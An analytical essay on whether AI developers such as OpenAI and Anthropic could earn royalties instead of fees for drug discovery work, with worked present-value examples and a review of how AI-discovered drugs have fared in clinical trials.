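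Neglected diseases are not an obvious way to satisfy Anthropic's shareholders. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* described curing disease as part of its plan to make a profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has some freedom to accept a lower return. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Treating a rare disease can also be very profitable, as Vertex showed with cystic fibrosis, but the two muscular dystrophies affect far fewer people than cystic fibrosis does.

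### Six research partnerships

The day after filing, Anthropic published *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which named six research partners. Five develop drugs: Bristol Myers Squibb, BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs, Enveda and Generate Biomedicines. The sixth, The Column Group, is an investment firm setting up a drug company called Pleiades. 凤凰网's article gives no fees, milestones, royalties or ownership terms for any of these partnerships.

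The work varied widely, and only some of it would give a supplier much of a claim on a drug. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, another Chinese-language report, describes the results at Divergence, which is developing a treatment for food allergies. Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs there in roughly a month with little human help. The treatment needs one part that binds to IgE, the antibody behind many allergic reactions, and another that strips IgE off immune cells. Early tests found three designs that could do the first job and 20 that could do the second. Three of those 20 worked better than an existing drug.

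If Divergence develops one of those designs, its records should show that the design came from Claude, so a contract could easily have attached a royalty to it. Anthropic may have negotiated one privately. The project was also immediately useful to Anthropic, because its scientists could see where Claude failed on a real drug problem. Anthropic said the partnerships had taught it how Claude needed to improve.

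At Enveda, Claude mostly checked paperwork. It reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more. The reviewers' time fell from 25.9 hours to 2.8. This might save Enveda a lot of money, but a royalty would make little sense because Enveda had already discovered the drug. Bristol Myers Squibb's project also comes after drug discovery. The company uses Claude to analyse trial plans and estimate their chances of success, and hopes to expand the work in 2027.

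Generate already designs drugs with its own AI. In the partnership, six of its scientists used Claude to redesign a genetic sequence for CAR-T therapy, in which doctors modify a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard sequence, and cells carrying it made about ten times as many tumour-recognising receptors.

Generate can earn milestones and royalties from its own customers. Novartis, for example, promised it more than $1 billion in milestone payments in a 2024 deal. If Generate used Claude for that kind of work, Novartis would owe Generate a royalty, and Generate would presumably owe Anthropic only a fee. A general AI supplier that also wanted a royalty would be asking for a second share of the same drug's sales.

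### Competition between suppliers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer tools for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* described such tools as becoming commodities that buyers can easily swap. Novo Nordisk uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude and Schrödinger's Bunsen. If OpenAI asked either company for a share of sales, the company could give the work to another supplier.

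Some competing software is free. In June 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with Recursion, released Boltz-2, which predicts how a molecule fits into a protein and how tightly it binds. Its licence lets companies use it commercially without paying, so they need only computers to run it and chemists who know how to use it.

Competition limits how much a royalty can cost the drug company. Suppose OpenAI asks for 4% of sales on a drug that would sell $1 billion a year for ten years. OpenAI would receive $400 million if the drug succeeded. A drug just entering nonclinical tests has about a 4.5% chance of approval, so the royalty would cost the company $18 million on average. If Anthropic offered the same work for $5 million, OpenAI would have to lower its rate to about 1.1% to match that price. OpenAI could ask for more than 1.1% because the company would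 pay the royalty years later, but Anthropic's fee would still set the limit.

A large drug company also has little need for the protection a royalty gives it when a drug fails. It runs dozens of programmes, and a few successes pay for the failures, so it can treat a wasted $5 million AI bill as a normal research expense.

The argument is weaker for projects as large as the ones Altman described. If a search needed $1 billion of computing, Anthropic would probably have to charge close to that too. The drug company could not avoid the cost by changing suppliers, and might be glad to share it. But Anthropic and Google could also offer to take a royalty, and the drug company could then choose the lowest rate.

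### Who might still agree to a royalty

A small biotechnology company may care more about saving cash now than about keeping all of its future sales revenue. Investors put $55 million into Tectora, a company Schrödinger helped found, and a $20 million AI bill would use more than a third of that. If Tectora paid with a royalty instead, it could spend the $20 million on laboratory work and trials.

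Other industries are moving in this direction. Hoffman (2026), in *AI Is changing the price of work*, predicted that AI companies would increasingly take a share of the money they make or save for customers and charge nothing upfront. One of her examples, ProsperAI, checks patients' insurance before medical procedures and is moving towards charging for each successful authorisation. Unlike a supplier to a new drug programme, ProsperAI finds out quickly whether it has earned its fee.

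Small companies also have other ways to save cash. They can apply to TuneLab, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic offers qualifying research projects up to $50,000 of free Claude use. That would cover only 0.25% of a $20 million AI bill, but many small companies will never need that much AI. Mithril went from an idea to its first mouse results in less than 18 months with one full-time employee, and most of its money probably went to the laboratories.

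Small companies, like large ones, might bring OpenAI their weaker programmes, because a founder who was confident in a drug could pay Anthropic's fee instead and keep all the sales revenue.

A supplier with a clearly better model could ask even a rich customer for more. If an approved drug would be worth $1 billion to a company, raising its chance of approval by one percentage point is worth $10 million on average, twice the fee in the earlier example. But the improvement is hard to prove before the trials are over. BigHat saw stronger binding within about ten weeks of starting its project with Claude, but binding is a weak predictor of whether a drug will work in patients. Ellis-Taitt (2026) noted in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that large drug companies can act on early gains without waiting for trial results. Early gains such as Enveda's shorter reviews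 are a good reason to pay a higher fee, but not necessarily a royalty.

A supplier might have its best chance of getting a royalty when it offers an unreleased model. The supplier's competitors would probably catch up, perhaps within months, but a drug patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. If several drug companies were trying to design a drug for the same target, six months with a better model might let one of them file first, and that company could reasonably give up a few percent of sales in return. It would also want the supplier to keep the model from its rivals in the meantime, so the supplier would lose those rivals' fees.

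A supplier with such a strong model might prefer to own the drugs. Anthropic already has the beginnings of a drug business, and OpenAI could buy one. Edward Kliphuis of Sofinnova, an investment firm, expects a leading AI developer to buy a drug company in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt. The buyer would get staff who know how to run trials, and could use its best models on its own drugs before selling access to others.

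## What a royalty on an early discovery would be worth

A supplier choosing between a fee and a royalty needs to know what the royalty is worth today. The usual measure is expected present value, in which each future payment is multiplied by the chance of receiving it and discounted for the wait. This value is small before anyone has discovered the drug. At typical odds, a 3% royalty on the sales of a reasonably successful drug is worth only about $1.2 million when the search begins.

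### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI takes a 3% royalty on whatever comes out of a new search. The search has a 4% chance of leading to an approved drug, which would launch in 11 years and sell an average of $480 million a year for ten years. OpenAI discounts future money at 10% a year, so $110 due in a year is worth $100 to it today.

1. If the drug succeeds, the royalty is 3% of $480 million, or $14.4 million a year. Over ten years that comes to $144 million.
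2. Ten yearly payments are worth 6.14 times a single payment on the launch date, because the later ones count for less. The royalty is therefore worth about $88 million at launch.
3. Launch is 11 years away, and at 10% a year money loses almost two-thirds of its value over that time. If approval were certain, the royalty would be worth $31 million today.
4. The chance of approval is only 4%, so the royalty is worth about $1.2 million.

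The table changes the example's figures, one at a time except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Value today |
|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million |
| 8% chance of approval | $2.5 million |
| 10% royalty | $4.1 million |
| Launch in 8 years | $1.7 million |
| Launch in 15 years | $0.8 million |
| Sales of $291 million a year | $0.8 million |
| 15% discount rate | $0.6 million |
| 8% chance, 10% royalty and launch in 8 years | $11.0 million |

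### How realistic the figures are

The 4% chance is probably too high. At the success rates given earlier, a candidate entering nonclinical tests has a 4.5% chance of approval, so a 4% chance overall would require nearly nine in ten searches to produce a candidate. If only half did, the royalty would be worth about $0.7 million. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a paper on AI in the life sciences, cites a higher estimate of 7.9% from the start of Phase I, which is about 5.4% from the start of nonclinical tests. Cancer drugs have less than a 5% chance of getting through all three trial phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

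Eleven years is also a little optimistic. OpenAI's paper gives 12 to 15 years from research to approval. The stages in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates add up to just under ten years, but they leave out the initial search for a drug.

Sales are the hardest figure to guess, even for drugs that work in the same way. Bristol Myers Squibb's psoriasis pill Sotyktu sold $291 million in 2025, three years after its launch. Pharmaphorum reported that some analysts think zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for the same target, could reach peak sales of $5 billion a year if it also wins approval for other diseases. If a drug averaged $3 billion a year for ten years, a 3% royalty on it would be worth $7.8 million at the start of the search. The example also assumes level sales from the first year. If sales climbed steadily to the same ten-year total, the royalty would be worth 14% less.

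AI could reduce the sales of each drug. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* argues that better tools will lead more companies to the same attractive targets, so each discovery will probably be worth less. Formation Bio develops drugs it buys from other companies, so it would benefit if they became cheaper, but the argument is plausible.

A 3% royalty is below Goodwin's 4.5% median for the lowest tier of early-stage contracts and close to the 3.4% average for universities. A supplier that doesn't contribute a molecule could hardly expect more. The 10% in the table is closer to what companies receive for drugs already in human trials.

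The 10% discount rate is close to the 10.5% that Recursion used to value Exscientia's platform. Venture investors often want a higher return, but part of that return makes up for their failed investments, and the 4% chance already accounts for failure.

### Comparing the royalty with the AI bill

If the search used $20 million worth of AI, as in the earlier examples, a royalty worth $1.2 million would return about 6% of that. To break even, OpenAI would need 48% of the drug's sales, or 19% if supplying the AI cost it only $8 million, and no drug company would agree to either rate.

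A royalty might work if it only had to cover a smaller cost. Insilico reports spending roughly $2.6 million to get from a target to a drug candidate, according to Santoro (2026) in the economics publication ProMarket. A 6.3% royalty would cover that, and this rate is within the normal range for early-stage deals. But many drug companies could pay the $2.6 million in cash and keep all of their sales revenue.

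Altman's figure of billions of dollars is much harder to justify. Even if approval were certain and OpenAI received all the revenue from the drug's sales, that revenue would be worth $1.03 billion today, before subtracting the cost of trials and manufacturing. At the example's 3% royalty, OpenAI would need about 800 programmes to recover $1 billion. An investment that large would make sense only if the computing led to many drugs, found one that sold far better than average, or greatly improved the odds of success.

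Specialist AI firms do much better by asking for money upfront. Novartis paid Isomorphic $12.5 million per target, ten times the value of the royalty in the example, and Isomorphic gets a royalty as well. The 20 largest drug companies signed at least 55 AI partnerships in five years, with more than $770 million upfront, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*. That averages $14 million per partnership, though many cover several programmes.

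OpenAI could reduce the risk of getting nothing by backing many programmes. If each had a 4% chance of approval, OpenAI would need 57 programmes for a 90% chance of at least one approval, because the chance of all 57 failing (0.96^57) is just under 10%. It could expect two or three approvals from the 57. At $20 million per programme, it would supply $1.14 billion of AI use in return for royalties worth about $71 million in total. If each programme had an 8% chance, 28 would be enough for the same 90% chance of at least one approval.

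This calculation assumes that the programmes succeed or fail independently. If they all relied on the same model and it had a systematic flaw, many might fail together, and OpenAI would need more programmes. Even 57 is more than the 40 allowed under Roche's deal with Recursion, of which Roche has started two.

### Albergotti's objection

Albergotti published his objection on the news site Semafor the day after Altman's interview. He accepted that AI can propose many promising molecules and that they do unusually well in Phase I. But he said they were no more likely than other molecules to win approval, because the bottleneck is trials rather than discovery. He also thought AI models of biology were still inaccurate because scientists have too little data to train them on. He compared OpenAI's idea to offering the novelist Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a share of the royalties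 on his next book.

OpenAI agrees with him about the bottleneck, and in its paper calls trials the longest, costliest and most failure-prone part of the process. It also cites Eroom's law, the finding that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over a similar period, DNA sequencing became a billion times more efficient and one important method of making new molecules improved 800-fold. So better discovery tools have failed before to produce more drugs for the money. Public databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market, according to an article in Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter.

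Early work still costs more than Albergotti's argument might suggest. It accounts for 40% of the total cost by Sertkaya and colleagues' fullest measure. AI that made this stage cheaper would be useful even if trials got no faster.

The comparison with Word fits some uses of AI. OpenAI estimates that about three-quarters of the people who use ChatGPT for advanced life-science work use it to find, compare and summarise published research. No drug company would pay a percentage of sales for that. The comparison fits less well when a model designs the molecule, because Word does not create the plots of King's novels. Lilly and Novartis have both agreed to pay Isomorphic royalties for design work, although Isomorphic supplies scientists as well as models.

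Albergotti also seems to be wrong about which side would refuse the deal, at least for expensive projects. King would be foolish to give up royalties for a cheap program. But a drug company that really needed $20 million worth of AI should be glad to get it for a royalty worth $1.2 million, and OpenAI would have more reason to refuse.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The most cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers behind their percentages. The table compares those percentages with later figures from Roland and with Chancellor's averages for all drugs.

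| Phase | Jayatunga and colleagues | Roland, latest three years | All drugs, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 succeeded (87.5%) | 75%; number of drugs not given | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 succeeded (40%) | About the same as drugs made without AI | 28.0% |
| Phase III | No results | Too few to analyse | 55.0% |

BCG considered a 40% success rate in Phase II ordinary. The data company PitchBook saw it as an improvement on an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook's figure also came from ten trials, almost certainly the same ten that BCG used, so it is not separate evidence. Ten trials are too few to show whether the drugs did better than average. If the true success rate were 28%, at least four out of ten drugs would succeed about 30% of the time by luck.

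The evidence for an advantage in Phase I is stronger, but AI may not fully explain that advantage. Bender and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, noted that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and types of molecule, where safety problems are less likely. A conventional company that made the same choices might do just as well. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results came from the companies themselves, and that companies use the label "AI-discovered" whether AI was used in a single step or the whole search.

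But if the Phase I advantage is real, Albergotti was wrong to say that these drugs are no more likely to win approval. If 75% of them pass Phase I and then face ordinary odds, their chance of approval from the start of nonclinical tests would rise from 4.5% to 7.2%, which would raise the value of the example royalty to about $2.2 million. According to Santoro, BCG made a similar calculation and estimated that AI would roughly double the end-to-end odds, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Roland pointed out that if AI were only helping weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, which has not happened so far.

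No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval as of 18 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Zasocitinib, which is awaiting an FDA decision, is the closest, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified the drug in 2020. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

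Insilico's lung drug rentosertib has a better claim to the label, because AI found the target as well as the molecule. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The Phase III trial began treating patients in September 2026. About 320 are due to take part, and the main results are due in October 2029. Generate Biomedicines is testing an asthma antibody, which it says it optimised with AI, in two Phase III trials of 786 people each. Results are expected from late 2028.

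Other drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a nerve disease, but the drug never got past an early trial, as Bilodeau reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Recursion dropped its leading drug in 2025 after early signs of a benefit did not last. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme when a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Better molecular design would not have helped if the target was wrong.

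These results all come from older AI, since the drugs that Jayatunga and colleagues counted had entered trials by the end of 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the record may understate what OpenAI's current models can do. But a drug company negotiating a royalty now has no trial results from those models, and will not have many until the 2030s.

### Could AI also shorten the trials?

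For the opposing view, Semafor cited Altman's remark that OpenAI might invest because this kind of science needs so much capital. That explains why a drug company might want OpenAI's help, but not how OpenAI would get its money back.

A better reply to Albergotti is that AI may speed up development as well as discovery. OpenAI's paper says AI can help companies design trials, find suitable patients and predict which treatment groups are likely to fail. It cites an estimate that such tools could shorten clinical development by more than 20%. The paper puts the median development time at 8.3 years, so a 20% cut would save about 20 months.

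AI may save a similar amount of time before trials begin. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that the investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 drug-industry leaders and insiders and found that AI was cutting preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%. A 70% cut to the 31 months in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates would save nearly 22 months. Together, the two savings would bring the launch forward by about three and a half years and raise the example royalty from $1.2 million to $1.7 million. The gain is useful, but it assumes the top of the survey's range and still would not cover a large AI bill.

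Drug companies are optimistic too. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in August that AI could substantially accelerate the company's research, and an AstraZeneca executive said AI could shorten development times, as BioSpace reported in September. The IQVIA Institute reported longer trials for 2025, which suggests that the industry as a whole has not benefited yet.

Formation Bio, which already works with OpenAI, has raised $600 million to buy drugs and develop them more cheaply. Its chief executive, Ben Liu, says nearly half of development costs come from the profit margins of the contractors that run trials. The company believes it can cut spending by 30% to 50% (Primack, 2026, *Formation raises $600 million to fix AI's biotech bottleneck*). Because Formation will own the drugs, it will benefit directly from lower costs. A supplier with a royalty on sales would benefit only if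 the savings led a company to continue with a drug it would otherwise have dropped.

If trials are the bottleneck, OpenAI might do better to ask for a royalty on a drug already in trials. A drug entering Phase III has about a 50% chance of approval and could launch in three and a half years. With the same sales and discount rate as before, a 1% royalty on it would be worth $10.7 million, nearly nine times as much as a 3% royalty on an undiscovered drug.

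A drug company might agree to this if OpenAI could clearly save time. Launching six months earlier would add about $240 million in sales before the patents expired, while the 1% royalty would cost $48 million over ten years. The two sides would also know within a few years whether the AI had helped. But the company would have less need to share the risk by then, and might prefer to pay a fee.

### What the drug company gives up

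A drug company that pays with a royalty owes nothing if the drug fails. If the drug succeeds, the royalty is a larger share of the company's profit than of its sales. Suppose the drug in the example earns a pre-royalty profit of 40% of sales, or $192 million a year. The 3% royalty would be $14.4 million, or 7.5% of that profit. If the profit were only 10% of sales, the royalty would be 30% of it. A company deciding which of two similar drugs to develop might therefore choose the one without a royalty.

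Small companies often sell a drug before it reaches the market, and the buyer normally takes on any royalty owed on it. The next table shows what a buyer could afford to pay for the same drug as it enters Phase III. The calculation assumes a 40% profit margin, a 50% chance of approval and a launch in three and a half years, and subtracts the $89 million average cost of Phase III.

| Royalties the buyer would owe to others | Most the buyer could pay |
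|---|---|
| None | $337 million |
| 3% to an AI supplier | $305 million |
| 3% to an AI supplier, 3.4% to a university and 4% to an antibody firm | $226 million |

The AI supplier's royalty alone lowers the price by 9.5%. All three royalties together lower it by a third, although they total only 10.4% of sales. The effect is so large because the buyer has to pay for the trial whether or not it owes royalties.

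Owing royalties can cause even more trouble when a small company licenses its drug instead of selling it. Goodwin's median royalty for drugs in human trials starts at 9.3%. A company that received 9.3% and owed an AI supplier 3% would pass on about a third of its royalty income. If it owed all three royalties in the table, it would pay out more than it received on each sale. It would have to persuade the larger company to take over some of the payments, probably by accepting a smaller upfront payment.

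A modest royalty does not usually prevent a sale. Lilly bought Morphic even though Schrödinger had royalties on Morphic's drugs. A disputed royalty could be a bigger obstacle. A buyer can lower its offer to account for a known 3% royalty, but it may not know how much to deduct if the AI supplier's contribution is unclear, and it might insist that the seller settle the claim first.

The drug company could avoid this by negotiating a right to buy out the royalty at an agreed price. In the example, a royalty of 3% of sales would be worth $32 million when the drug entered Phase III. OpenAI might welcome getting the money several years before launch, but only about 9% of candidates that start nonclinical tests reach Phase III. To recover $20 million for each candidate that starts those tests, OpenAI would have to charge about $222 million per buyout, roughly two-thirds of what a buyer could pay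 for the whole drug.
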